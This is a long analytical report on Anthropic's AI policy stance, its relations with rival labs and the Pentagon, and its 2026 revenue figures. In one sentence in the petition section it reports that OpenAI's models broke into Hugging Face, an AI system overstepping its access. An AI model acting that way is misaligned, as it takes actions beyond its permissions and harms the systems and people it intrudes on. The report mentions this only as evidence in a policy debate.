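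By October 2025, Silicon Valley firms other than Anthropic had put more than $100 million into political groups promoting AI ahead of the 2026 elections, Gizmodo reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. One such group had money from an OpenAI founder. If frontier labs as a class expected to profit from strict rules, more of them would presumably have spent money supporting them. This spending doesn't settle what Anthropic wants, since a company can seek an advantage over the rest of its industry, but it makes it hard to argue that the AI industry as a whole is funding a push for regulation to benefit itself.

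### A regulator modeled on aviation

In June 2026 Amodei decided that transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if they are badly designed or operated. He proposed an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outside parties would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks.

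Regulatory capture is a reasonable worry with an agency like this. Anthropic's staff would know more about frontier models than most of the officials regulating them, and some of those officials might hope to work for Anthropic later. Anthropic anticipated part of the problem in its framework, where it suggested that evaluators certify their financial independence and perhaps wait before taking jobs at the labs. An agency could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random, so that a company could not choose the most lenient. Pooled or public money could pay for their work. Public funding would also lower costs for mid-sized rivals, which a company trying to raise those costs should not want.

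OpenAI had published its own federal framework eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* says that evaluators under OpenAI's framework could not block a model's release, and calls Anthropic's answer sharply different. Anthropic wanted its own releases to be subject to a blocking power that its main competitor had left out. The same power would apply to OpenAI, and the firm that Salop and Scheffman describe also volunteers for burdens. But Anthropic and OpenAI are similar in size and sell similar products, so it is difficult to see why blocking would hurt OpenAI more.

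### Chip controls

Chip controls fit the theories better, because denying rivals something they need is a standard way to raise their costs. Amodei wants the United States and its allies to share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries, and he supports two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step. Chinese labs such as Moonshot sell cheap alternatives to Claude, and Anthropic would face less competition if those labs could not buy the chips to train better ones. Nvidia would bear much of the cost through lost sales.

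Someone who sincerely feared an AI-powered dictatorship would also ask for chip controls. Amodei thinks a country with very powerful AI could defeat one that is three years behind as easily as modern soldiers could defeat medieval ones. If he believes that, helping an authoritarian government build such AI would be reckless, regardless of the effect on Anthropic's sales. His support for chip controls is therefore very weak evidence about his motives, since self-interest and sincere fear explain it equally well.

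The same is true of Fable 5's restrictions on questions about AI development.

### The draft federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft is better evidence than most of the company's essays because Anthropic did not write it for the public. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

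The draft bill was considerably weaker than the framework. The table compares the two, using the accounts of the draft in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

| Subject | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Government sets standards and explores licensing | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and vouch for themselves; labs may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result |
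| Blocking a model | Several options, including orders from an agency or lawsuits only | Commerce must persuade a federal court, which gives no deference to Commerce or the evaluators |
| Danger required | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
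| Updating the rules | An agency reviews yearly which developers the law covers and can write further rules | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or define a safe model |

Safety advocates were furious about the draft and compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. That bill includes standards and licenses for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, warned that without them, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that a judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer and users, but not how leaving it available might harm the public.

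The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Anthropic was not alone in proposing to override state laws, since the FRONTIER Act would override many of the same ones. In July, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called an earlier version of the Obernolte and Trahan proposal the best federal framework yet, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping effect on state laws.

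Hashim acknowledged that Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security at AI companies, and on models that escape control or automate AI research, but he still thought it put Anthropic's business interests ahead of its safety concerns. He also suggested that the company was protecting itself after the government had targeted it. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have suspended a model, and only with a judge's approval. This would have made it much harder to issue the June export order, which Howard Lutnick imposed in an afternoon without that approval.

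This explanation seems better than the one Sacks offers. His theory predicts heavy rules that only Anthropic can afford, but the draft proposed light ones, with cheap evaluators and a government that could rarely intervene. A mid-sized lab could have lived with them quite easily. The draft looks like the kind of regulation most companies want for themselves: predictable, undemanding and the same in every state. This is consistent with Stigler's broader idea that industries shape regulation for their own benefit, but not with the idea that Anthropic was trying to crush its rivals.

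Anthropic's safety allies also read the details of its leaked bill, which Yandle's Baptists (those who support a regulation on moral grounds) often fail to do, and rejected them within days. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, noted that the lab long seen as promoting safety was now on the defensive.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see what the framework might look like as a bill. He said the draft did not include everything the company wanted, that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and that Anthropic would revise that wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this reply missed the main problem. In his view, a company that shows Congress a draft is telling Congress what it would accept, and other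 lobbyists will try to weaken the draft from there.

Amodei went further in a long post in December. He said he had not read the text himself and that his team had gone beyond its task by producing what looked like a complete bill, EconoTimes reported. This makes a careful scheme by Amodei less likely, though it suggests surprisingly loose control over the company's main request to Congress. He denied that Anthropic had given up on stricter rules. According to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), which published a Chinese translation of the post, he promised to support five measures:

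- internal risk assessments
- mandatory testing and audits
- evaluators who work inside the labs with access similar to employees'
- waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
- powers to delay or block a model on safety grounds

He also wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. He was now roughly back to the June position on state laws and had gone further than it on slowing development. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception of his proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

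### Positions that cost Anthropic money

Anthropic's defenders can point to two decisions that are hard to explain as attempts to make money. The company refused the Pentagon's terms and lost the military as a customer. By Amodei's account, it also gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Neither decision was about regulating AI, so they don't directly refute the charge of regulatory capture, but they make it less likely that the company's stated principles are only for show.

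When Sacks attacked Anthropic in 2025, the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman called it "one of the good guys" (Fortune, 2025). Hoffman's firm had invested in Anthropic, so his praise is weak evidence. Newcomer and Dotan (2026) made a better argument in *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*. They accepted that regulation often helps established companies, and recalled that Facebook had once asked for regulation in a way that looked calculated. But they thought Anthropic's people had worried about AI for too long and too consistently to be pretending.

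They also thought that this sincerity had been good for business. Many of the best AI researchers care about safety and prefer to work for a company that does too, and hiring them leads to better models. Warnings may also serve as advertising, since a model that could threaten global security sounds very capable. The company could profit in both ways even if Congress never passed a law.

People tend to examine an inconvenient belief more carefully than a profitable one. If Anthropic's caution had driven away its best researchers and half its customers, its leaders might have found reasons to worry less. Amodei may therefore be sincere and still too confident that what is good for the world is also good for Anthropic.

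### Why the motive does not settle the policy

Bootleggers profited from Sunday closing laws, but their profits didn't affect whether the laws reduced drunkenness. Similarly, whether governments should test frontier models depends on how dangerous the models are, how well tests can detect the danger and what the tests would cost, whatever the motives of the companies that propose testing.

Kahn argued for some regulation by comparing it to food safety rules for restaurants. Large chains probably comply with those rules more easily than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few people would want to abolish the rules. The comparison has limits, since opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so AI has fewer competitors to lose. But it shows that a rule can favor large companies somewhat and still be worth having.

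Anthropic's motives matter more when outsiders have to take its word for something. They can judge a proposed threshold for themselves, but they can't easily check the company's unpublished evidence about what its models can do. A frightening claim should have stronger evidence behind it when Anthropic stands to gain more from making it.

Some of Anthropic's behavior cannot separate the explanations. In February it dropped its promise to pause on its own, and then it asked for rules that would bind everyone. A company that sincerely feared a race would do this, and so would one that wanted to burden its rivals. Other observations would be more useful:

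- **Changes to the exemptions.** If smaller labs began taking Anthropic's customers and it then asked for a lower revenue threshold without new evidence of danger, the capture theory would look much stronger.
- **Help for competitors.** A company that cares mainly about safety should welcome free government testing for mid-sized labs. One that wants to raise their costs should quietly oppose it.
- **Rules that hurt the leader most.** Waiting periods on automated AI research would cost the most to whichever lab was furthest ahead. Support for them while Anthropic leads would be good evidence of sincerity, and support only after it fell behind would be evidence of the opposite.
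- **Private requests.** Draft bills and notes from meetings with lawmakers are more revealing than essays. The October draft suggests that in private Anthropic was asking for less regulation than it did in public.

Amodei said in December that he would personally lobby for AI rules in the states and in Washington over the coming months. He also said people would soon see Anthropic support what it had promised to support. The clearest test will be whether it supports a state bill that is stricter than the October draft and that OpenAI and Google oppose.

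## Contracts, court briefs and joint statements that show cooperation

Several companies that disagreed with Anthropic about open-weight models in July had supported it against the Pentagon in March. Microsoft and trade associations that represent Apple, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI asked a judge to suspend the supply-chain designation. Some Google and OpenAI employees went further than their employers by defending Anthropic's limits on military use. In the following months, Anthropic also issued public statements alongside its rivals, accepted money from them and rented their computers.

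### Who supported Anthropic against the Pentagon

Most of the corporate supporters were careful to distinguish opposing the designation from agreeing with Anthropic about surveillance or autonomous weapons. The table draws on the briefs, The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic* and a Financial Times article that the Argentine newspaper El Cronista published in Spanish.

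| Supporter | Main objection to the designation | View of Anthropic's two limits |
|---|---|---|
| Four trade associations | The Pentagon skipped procedures that contractors rely on | Took no position |
| Microsoft | Contractors would have to rebuild products immediately | Opposed domestic mass surveillance and machines that could start a war |
| OpenAI | Anthropic did not deserve the label | Signed a Pentagon deal that Amodei called "safety theater" |
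| 37 OpenAI and Google employees | Punishing one lab would harm American AI | Agreed with them |
| 22 former military leaders and officials | Congress wrote the law for foreign adversaries | Concentrated on the law |
| Civil-liberties groups | The government was trying to change a company's speech | Defended Anthropic's right to set them |

In CCIA's *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations* (2026), filed on March 13, the trade associations were the most explicit in saying that they had not come to court "to defend Anthropic's contract positions" or to judge any AI safety restriction. They accepted that the Pentagon may buy on whatever terms it likes. But they had urged it to take its concerns about Anthropic to the federal council that assesses supply-chain threats, whose work had led to exclusion orders against only one company, Acronis, and its affiliate. They argued that if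 officials could skip that step after a failed negotiation, technology companies might decide that government work was not worth the risk.

Their members also had money at stake because, as CCIA's June brief explained, many build Claude into products they sell to the government. When Judge Lin struck down the designation in August, TechNet, one of the four associations, welcomed the "certainty" her ruling gave the industry. TechNet's statement did not mention surveillance or weapons.

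Microsoft had an even more direct interest, because it had built Anthropic's technology into products it sells to the military (Microsoft, 2026). It pointed out that Hegseth had given the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude but contractors no time. Microsoft would have to find every place where its military products depended on Claude, rebuild those products and perhaps renegotiate the contracts. It asked for a temporary pause, which would also give the two sides time to reach a settlement.

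Microsoft added that, as a matter of principle, nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in a way that lets autonomous machines "independently start a war". This supports only part of Anthropic's position, although The Decoder took it as explicit support. A drone that chose and killed a target by itself in a war already under way would break Anthropic's rule on weapons but not Microsoft's. Microsoft was trying to help a partner without losing the Pentagon as a customer. It wrote that it thought the government shared its view, and a spokesperson told Washington Technology that everyone involved had common goals (*Microsoft takes Anthropic's side in DOD fight*, 2026).

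The law firm Crowell & Moring represented both Microsoft and the trade associations, so the two briefs are not entirely independent opinions. Still, both clients publicly opposed one of the world's largest technology buyers, and the Financial Times noted that the big technology companies had mostly kept quiet while Trump disrupted their supply chains and visas.

OpenAI's support was the most awkward. It belongs to TechNet and told the Pentagon that Anthropic should not get the label, but it had also made its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei called Sam Altman's public statements about the deal "straight up lies". Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) interprets this as a veiled reply. Despite the dispute, OpenAI evidently saw a danger in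 a government that could blacklist an AI lab.

### Employees who agreed with the limits

Thirty-seven employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and senior researchers at both companies, filed a brief endorsing Anthropic's reasoning. They argued that current models make things up, that even developers cannot fully explain the models' decisions, and that nobody can undo a lethal mistake. They also wrote that people change their behavior once they know a government can watch everyone. For example, a journalist might hesitate to call a source in the military, even if no official had ever looked at the journalist's records.

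They signed in a personal capacity, so their brief doesn't show what Google or OpenAI thought. Nearly 900 employees of the two companies had also signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse to supply AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signers believed the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and they wanted to show that staff at both companies agreed. OpenAI went ahead with its deal despite the letter.

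Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the contract. Her resignation is stronger evidence of conviction than a signature, because she gave up a senior job. But one OpenAI employee reportedly withdrew a signature in June.

Some of Anthropic's other supporters had little to gain commercially. Nearly 150 retired judges filed a brief, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Former Judges Side With Anthropic*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and its allies argued that the First Amendment protects Claude's safeguards as design choices (EFF, 2026). Dean Ball, who had written much of the Trump administration's AI plan, called the designation by far the most damaging policy decision he had seen in his lifetime. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank close to the technology industry's right wing, also helped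 organize a brief.

Some people in the industry also defended the Pentagon. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, thought the Pentagon should have been harsher. Keith Rabois, an investor whose firm was an early backer of OpenAI, called Anthropic a fraud, and partners at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to Amodei telling an elected government how to use AI. The Financial Times judged these critics to be a minority. Alec Stapp, whose think tank co-signed one of the briefs, said people in technology still disagreed a great deal about who should control military AI but broadly agreed that the retaliation was excessive. The evidence fits his description well, since Anthropic had wide support in opposing the punishment but much less, at least among corporations, in defending the two limits.

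### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, the day after Amodei explained why Anthropic would not sign the open-weights letter, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They worried that AI systems that do AI research might improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of that research. They did not ask any lab to slow down yet.

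The signers wanted government help because no lab wants to slow down alone, the same reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its promise to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two labs might both prefer slowing down together to racing each other, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. A promise to slow down is useful only if each lab can check that the other is keeping it. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, also noted that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust problems, since the law restricts agreements between competitors.

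Only individuals signed this petition, including Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders and many employees, although Axios wrote in its article on Anthropic's isolation that the company had "joined" it. Anthropic then endorsed it as a company, writing, "We support this petition, signed by our CEO, several co-founders, and senior staff." OpenAI published its own supportive statement, as Mowshowitz recorded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI.

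*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the first day, had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison counted 1,324 by August 2. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Musk's xAI was the only notable absence.

Mowshowitz also published an early count by Andrew Trask, who used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each workforce.

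| Company | Signatories | Estimated share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's, and they supplied a little under half of all the signatures. These rates rely on rough headcounts from LinkedIn, but the differences are large. Support was broad among senior researchers at the rival labs and fairly thin among their other employees.

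The signatories also disagreed about what should happen next. Ball, by then at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need one soon, or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, complained that the wording understated the danger. Vaguer statements attract more signatories, and this one contained no requests to the companies themselves.

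Even so, the petition is good evidence that Anthropic was not alone in its fears. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, found the agreement striking in an industry with so many bitter rivalries. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month, which probably persuaded more people at rival labs than any of Amodei's essays.

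### Statements with rivals and the White House

Anthropic's cooperation with its rivals became more formal after the summer. On August 27 it joined OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and more than 100 other companies in warning that hospitals, water plants and other organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

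A month later, on September 29, Amodei signed an accord at the White House with President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and form board committees to review the results. The accord was voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already doing some of these things. Amodei told reporters that the way to deal with AI's risks was "still under discussion". His signature shows that the White House was willing to include him seven months after Trump had ordered agencies to drop Claude, though he conceded very little by signing.

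### The cryptography statement of December 5

Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on December 5, 2026, about weaknesses in mathematics used for internet security. Much of that security depends on problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to reverse. Researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to the statement (Anthropic, 2026).

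The companies did not disclose their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

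They issued the statement on Saturday, at the end of a confusing week. On Monday, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on some of the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency called for faster upgrades because of private warnings from AI companies, and eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described the statement as part of a coordinated effort with the Trump administration to prevent more panic.

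OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated on what to tell the public about the discoveries, though they had not worked together on the discoveries themselves. If either lab had published its method, the other would have gained little by keeping its own method secret. Each could also easily see whether the other had published. Agreeing to slow down research would be much harder, because a lab could secretly break its promise.

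*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) called the companies' joint statement rare. The statement shows that their leaders, who had publicly insulted each other in March, could agree on a sensitive text under pressure, but it does not establish a lasting alliance. The White House shared the statement on X. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, praised cooperation between the companies and the government, although the Pentagon had still not readmitted Claude when Anthropic sold its shares in November.

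### Investors and suppliers who disagreed with Anthropic

Amazon remained an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, even though it signed the open-weights letter and passed on the warning that led to the June export order. Nvidia was one of at least 40 investors that put $30 billion into Anthropic in February, and its chief executive led the campaign for the letter in July. Some of Anthropic's venture capital investors had tried to broker a deal with the Pentagon.

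Anthropic also buys computing from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, a competing lab. By early May it was renting one of Musk's data centers to cope with its growth, according to a headline in Fortune. The reported price is $1 billion or more a month. Shared views on AI policy can hardly explain the arrangement, since SpaceX had signed the open-weights letter and xAI's staff had not signed the pacing petition.

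Anthropic has accepted investment from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which is evidence that it was not short of backers. This money is harder to reconcile with its principles, because both countries are monarchies and Amodei has warned about authoritarian governments. Accepting it suggests that his distrust of autocracies had limits, but it does not strictly contradict his warnings. An investor receives a share of the profits, whereas a government that buys advanced chips can train its own models, and the founders' special share keeps any outside investor from taking control. Still, a company that expects to need more money from the same investors has a reason to avoid offending them.

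### Why companies cooperate without trust

A rival may profit from supplying Anthropic even if the deal makes Anthropic stronger. Suppose a company could earn $300 million a month by running its own AI in its data center, and a competitor offers $1 billion a month to rent it. Renting would bring in $700 million a month more, minus any sales the company loses because the competitor has more computing power. Whatever it thinks of the competitor's personality or politics, the company should refuse only if it expects those losses to exceed $700 million a month or thinks the long-term damage would outweigh the rent.

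A friend-of-the-court brief can similarly serve the filer's own legal interests. It costs a large company very little, and a ruling against the Pentagon would protect that company as well as Anthropic. Microsoft would have had a reason to object even to the designation of a supplier it disliked, if its products depended on that supplier.

Contracts also reduce the need for trust. A data center agreement can specify the number of chips, the price and the penalty for an outage, and a court can enforce it. A supplier's future products are much harder to cover in a contract, which is why Figma could be a paying customer of Anthropic and still feel misled. The surviving deals therefore strongly suggest that partners expected Anthropic to pay its bills and deliver its models, but they are only weak evidence that those partners would share their product plans with it.

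In March Microsoft went to court to keep Claude in its military products, and in June it limited its employees' use of Fable 5.

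## Revenue, customer data and the share prospectus

Microsoft bought shares in Anthropic in November 2026 despite its caution about Fable 5. The accounts Anthropic published for that share sale are the best available evidence on whether its quarrels lost it business. Revenue grew in every quarter for which there are figures, but much more slowly after June, around the time founders told the Journal they were moving to cheaper models.

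### Revenue by quarter

*Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents a ChatGPT analysis of the prospectus that puts revenue at $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026 and $11.555 billion for the second quarter. That leaves $4.731 billion for the first quarter, slightly more than the $4.585 billion for all of 2025. An AI-written summary is a weak source for anything that requires judgment, but these figures are close to those that Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst, derived from press reports. In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (2026), he arrived at $4.8 billion for the first quarter and $11.6 billion for the second.

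Anthropic added its third-quarter results on November 2 in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Revenue was $17 billion, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on the previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (implied) | $4.73 billion | | |
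| Second | $11.56 billion | $6.82 billion | 6.82 ÷ 4.73 = 144% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 5.4 ÷ 11.56 = 47% |

The percentages exaggerate the slowdown, because the same number of extra dollars is a smaller percentage of a larger total. If Anthropic had added $6.82 billion in the third quarter, as it did in the second, its growth would still have dropped to 59%. The larger base therefore accounts for most of the fall from 144% to 47%. The rest of the fall occurred because the third-quarter increase was about $1.4 billion smaller than the second-quarter increase.

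Growth of 144% a quarter could not have lasted in any case. After two more years at that rate, Anthropic's quarterly revenue would have been over $14 trillion, far more than the US economy produces in a quarter.

Monthly estimates look worse. Anthropic calculates its run-rate by multiplying its latest month's revenue by 12, so the $65 billion run-rate reported for the end of July implies about $5.4 billion for that month. 赵's *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好* cites an estimate by the financial blog ZeroHedge that revenue grew only 3.4% a month in August and September, down from a monthly rate of about 33% earlier in the year. ZeroHedge used a preliminary third-quarter total of $16.8 billion, and the same method gives about 4.5% with the final total of $17 billion.

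These monthly figures depend heavily on July. If $65 billion was the pace on the last day of July rather than for the whole month, growth in the next two months was higher, at 6.6% on the preliminary total. Fable 5 returned on July 1, and customers may have rushed through work they had postponed, which would make August and September look flat by comparison.

Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue from cloud sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue and records the partner's share as a cost. OpenAI counts only the part it keeps, according to Goldman Sachs analysts whom 赵 cites. This makes Anthropic's revenue look higher than it should relative to OpenAI's, but Anthropic's own quarters remain comparable with one another.

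### The third-quarter loss

Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributed the change to computing capacity that Anthropic had rented on expensive short-term contracts.

The loss fits poorly with the claim that customers were leaving Anthropic. The company is unlikely to have spent $5 billion on extra computing in one quarter if its existing machines were idle. It may have used some of the capacity to train new models, though, so the spending is only a rough sign of demand.

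The third-quarter net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no money. Mowshowitz explained an earlier loss of about $80 billion in the same way.

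In mid-October, Anthropic told investors that it was profitable on an "adjusted" basis. Mowshowitz quoted Bloomberg's figure of an 11% adjusted operating margin, but under standard accounting the margin was about minus 3%. 赵 pointed out that press accounts of the October meeting did not explain which costs the company had left out.

### Data on business spending

Total revenue can rise even when many customers leave. Suppose Anthropic had 100 customers who each paid $1 million a quarter, and 10 of them left in anger. If the other 90 increased their spending by 63%, total revenue would still grow by 47%. According to Hetzscholdt's summary, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, but a single count can't show how many others had left.

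Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, publishes an AI Index based on its customers' transactions. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) describes an edition covering more than 85,000 US businesses. Spending by the top 1% of AI users peaked in July. If that group is 1% of the whole sample, it contains about 850 companies.

The measure peaked in the month of the reported backlash, but it covers AI spending in general, so a company that left Anthropic for OpenAI at a similar price would not have changed the total. The stall fits better with heavy users trying to save money by using less AI or moving work to cheaper models.

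Ramp's figures on tokens suggest that customers moved to cheaper models. According to 赵, usage was still growing quickly while spending was flat at best, because open-source models were taking a larger share of the market and pulling down prices. That supports the founders who told the Journal they were switching. But 赵 gives no number for the open-source share, and also reports that the price of Anthropic's own tokens had reached a record low on an index published by Ornn. If closed models were getting cheaper too, usage could grow faster than spending without anyone changing supplier.

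Ramp's sample also has limits:

- It includes only American businesses that chose to use Ramp, so it has nothing on Anthropic's foreign customers and may underrepresent very large companies with their own payment systems.
- A business that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud pays Amazon, and its bill may not separate Claude from storage or other services.
- A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers pays for hardware and electricity. In the data, its switch may look like a decision to use less AI.
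- A payment record contains no reason for the payment. A founder who distrusts Anthropic and one who wants a lower bill look identical.

The data are therefore reasonable evidence that American businesses were economizing on AI from July, and weak evidence of anger at one supplier.

### Other explanations for slower growth

Anthropic's own shortage of computing power could explain much of the $1.4 billion shortfall, since it could have held back sales even if demand was strong. The company had been limiting customers' use since the spring, and its expensive short-term contracts suggest that it was still short in the summer.

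Price is another possible explanation. A customer who saved 25% by moving to Fable 5.1 in September would have to use it for a third more work to pay Anthropic the same amount. Meanwhile, Meta, Google and Chinese developers of open-weight models were entering the market at steep discounts, according to 赵.

Mowshowitz put more weight on the quality of the models. He thought Anthropic had struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI and others, because people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This comparison suggests that the slowdown was partly specific to Anthropic, which a general search for savings would not explain. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

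He also listed Fable's data retention rule, the grievance most clearly connected to revenue because it kept some banks and law firms from using the model, whatever they thought of Dario Amodei. Anthropic's remedy came two-thirds of the way through the quarter, so most of any recovery would appear later. The open-weights letter, by comparison, seems unlikely to make a customer cancel a contract.

Sales by type of customer would help to separate these explanations, because total revenue would look much the same under both. If fear of Anthropic as a competitor was driving companies away, software firms should have cut back more than airlines or manufacturers, which have no reason to expect a rival product from an AI lab. If a shortage of computing capacity was the cause, the slowdown should have been worst for the largest models and at the busiest hours.

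### What the June outage could have cost

The June export order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline from the night of June 12 until July 1, so nearly all the lost sales belong to the second quarter. That lowered the base for measuring third-quarter growth and made the growth look faster, so the order does not explain why growth slowed in the third quarter.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $47 billion in May, or $129 million a day, and a reported $65 billion at the end of July, or $178 million a day. If it would have earned $150 million a day in late June without the outage, its revenue over the 18 days would have been $2.7 billion. On that assumption, the outage cannot have cost more than $2.7 billion unless it also drove customers away from the older models or kept customers away after the 18 days.

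The affected models would have brought in only part of that money. They had been on sale for three days, so nobody outside the company can know what share they would have reached. The table uses three assumptions. The last column adds the full loss back to the second quarter and recalculates third-quarter growth.

| Assumed share of revenue from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Loss if customers bought nothing instead | Loss if half the work moved to older models | Third-quarter growth without the outage |
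|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $270 million | $135 million | 44% |
| 25% | $675 million | $338 million | 39% |
| 50% | $1.35 billion | $675 million | 32% |

A 50% share is probably too high for models that new, and many customers presumably went back to Opus 4.8, which kept working. The direct loss seems most likely to have been a few hundred million dollars, only a few percent of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter.

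The calculation leaves out customers who decided in June that they needed a second supplier, and foreign partners who were still waiting for Mythos in July. Both groups would have reduced sales in the third quarter, which daily revenue from June doesn't cover.

### Warnings in the prospectus

Government agencies account for less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to a draft of the prospectus seen by Reuters and reported in International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026). Losing the Pentagon as a direct customer therefore cost the company little revenue. Anthropic warned investors that hostile government measures could also hurt it indirectly, by damaging its reputation among customers, business partners, employees and investors.

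Anthropic went further in the public version, writing that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic also told investors that measures like the June export order could happen again, according to The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026). Nolan's article lists possible nationalization among the political risks and Amodei's personal reputation among the business risks.

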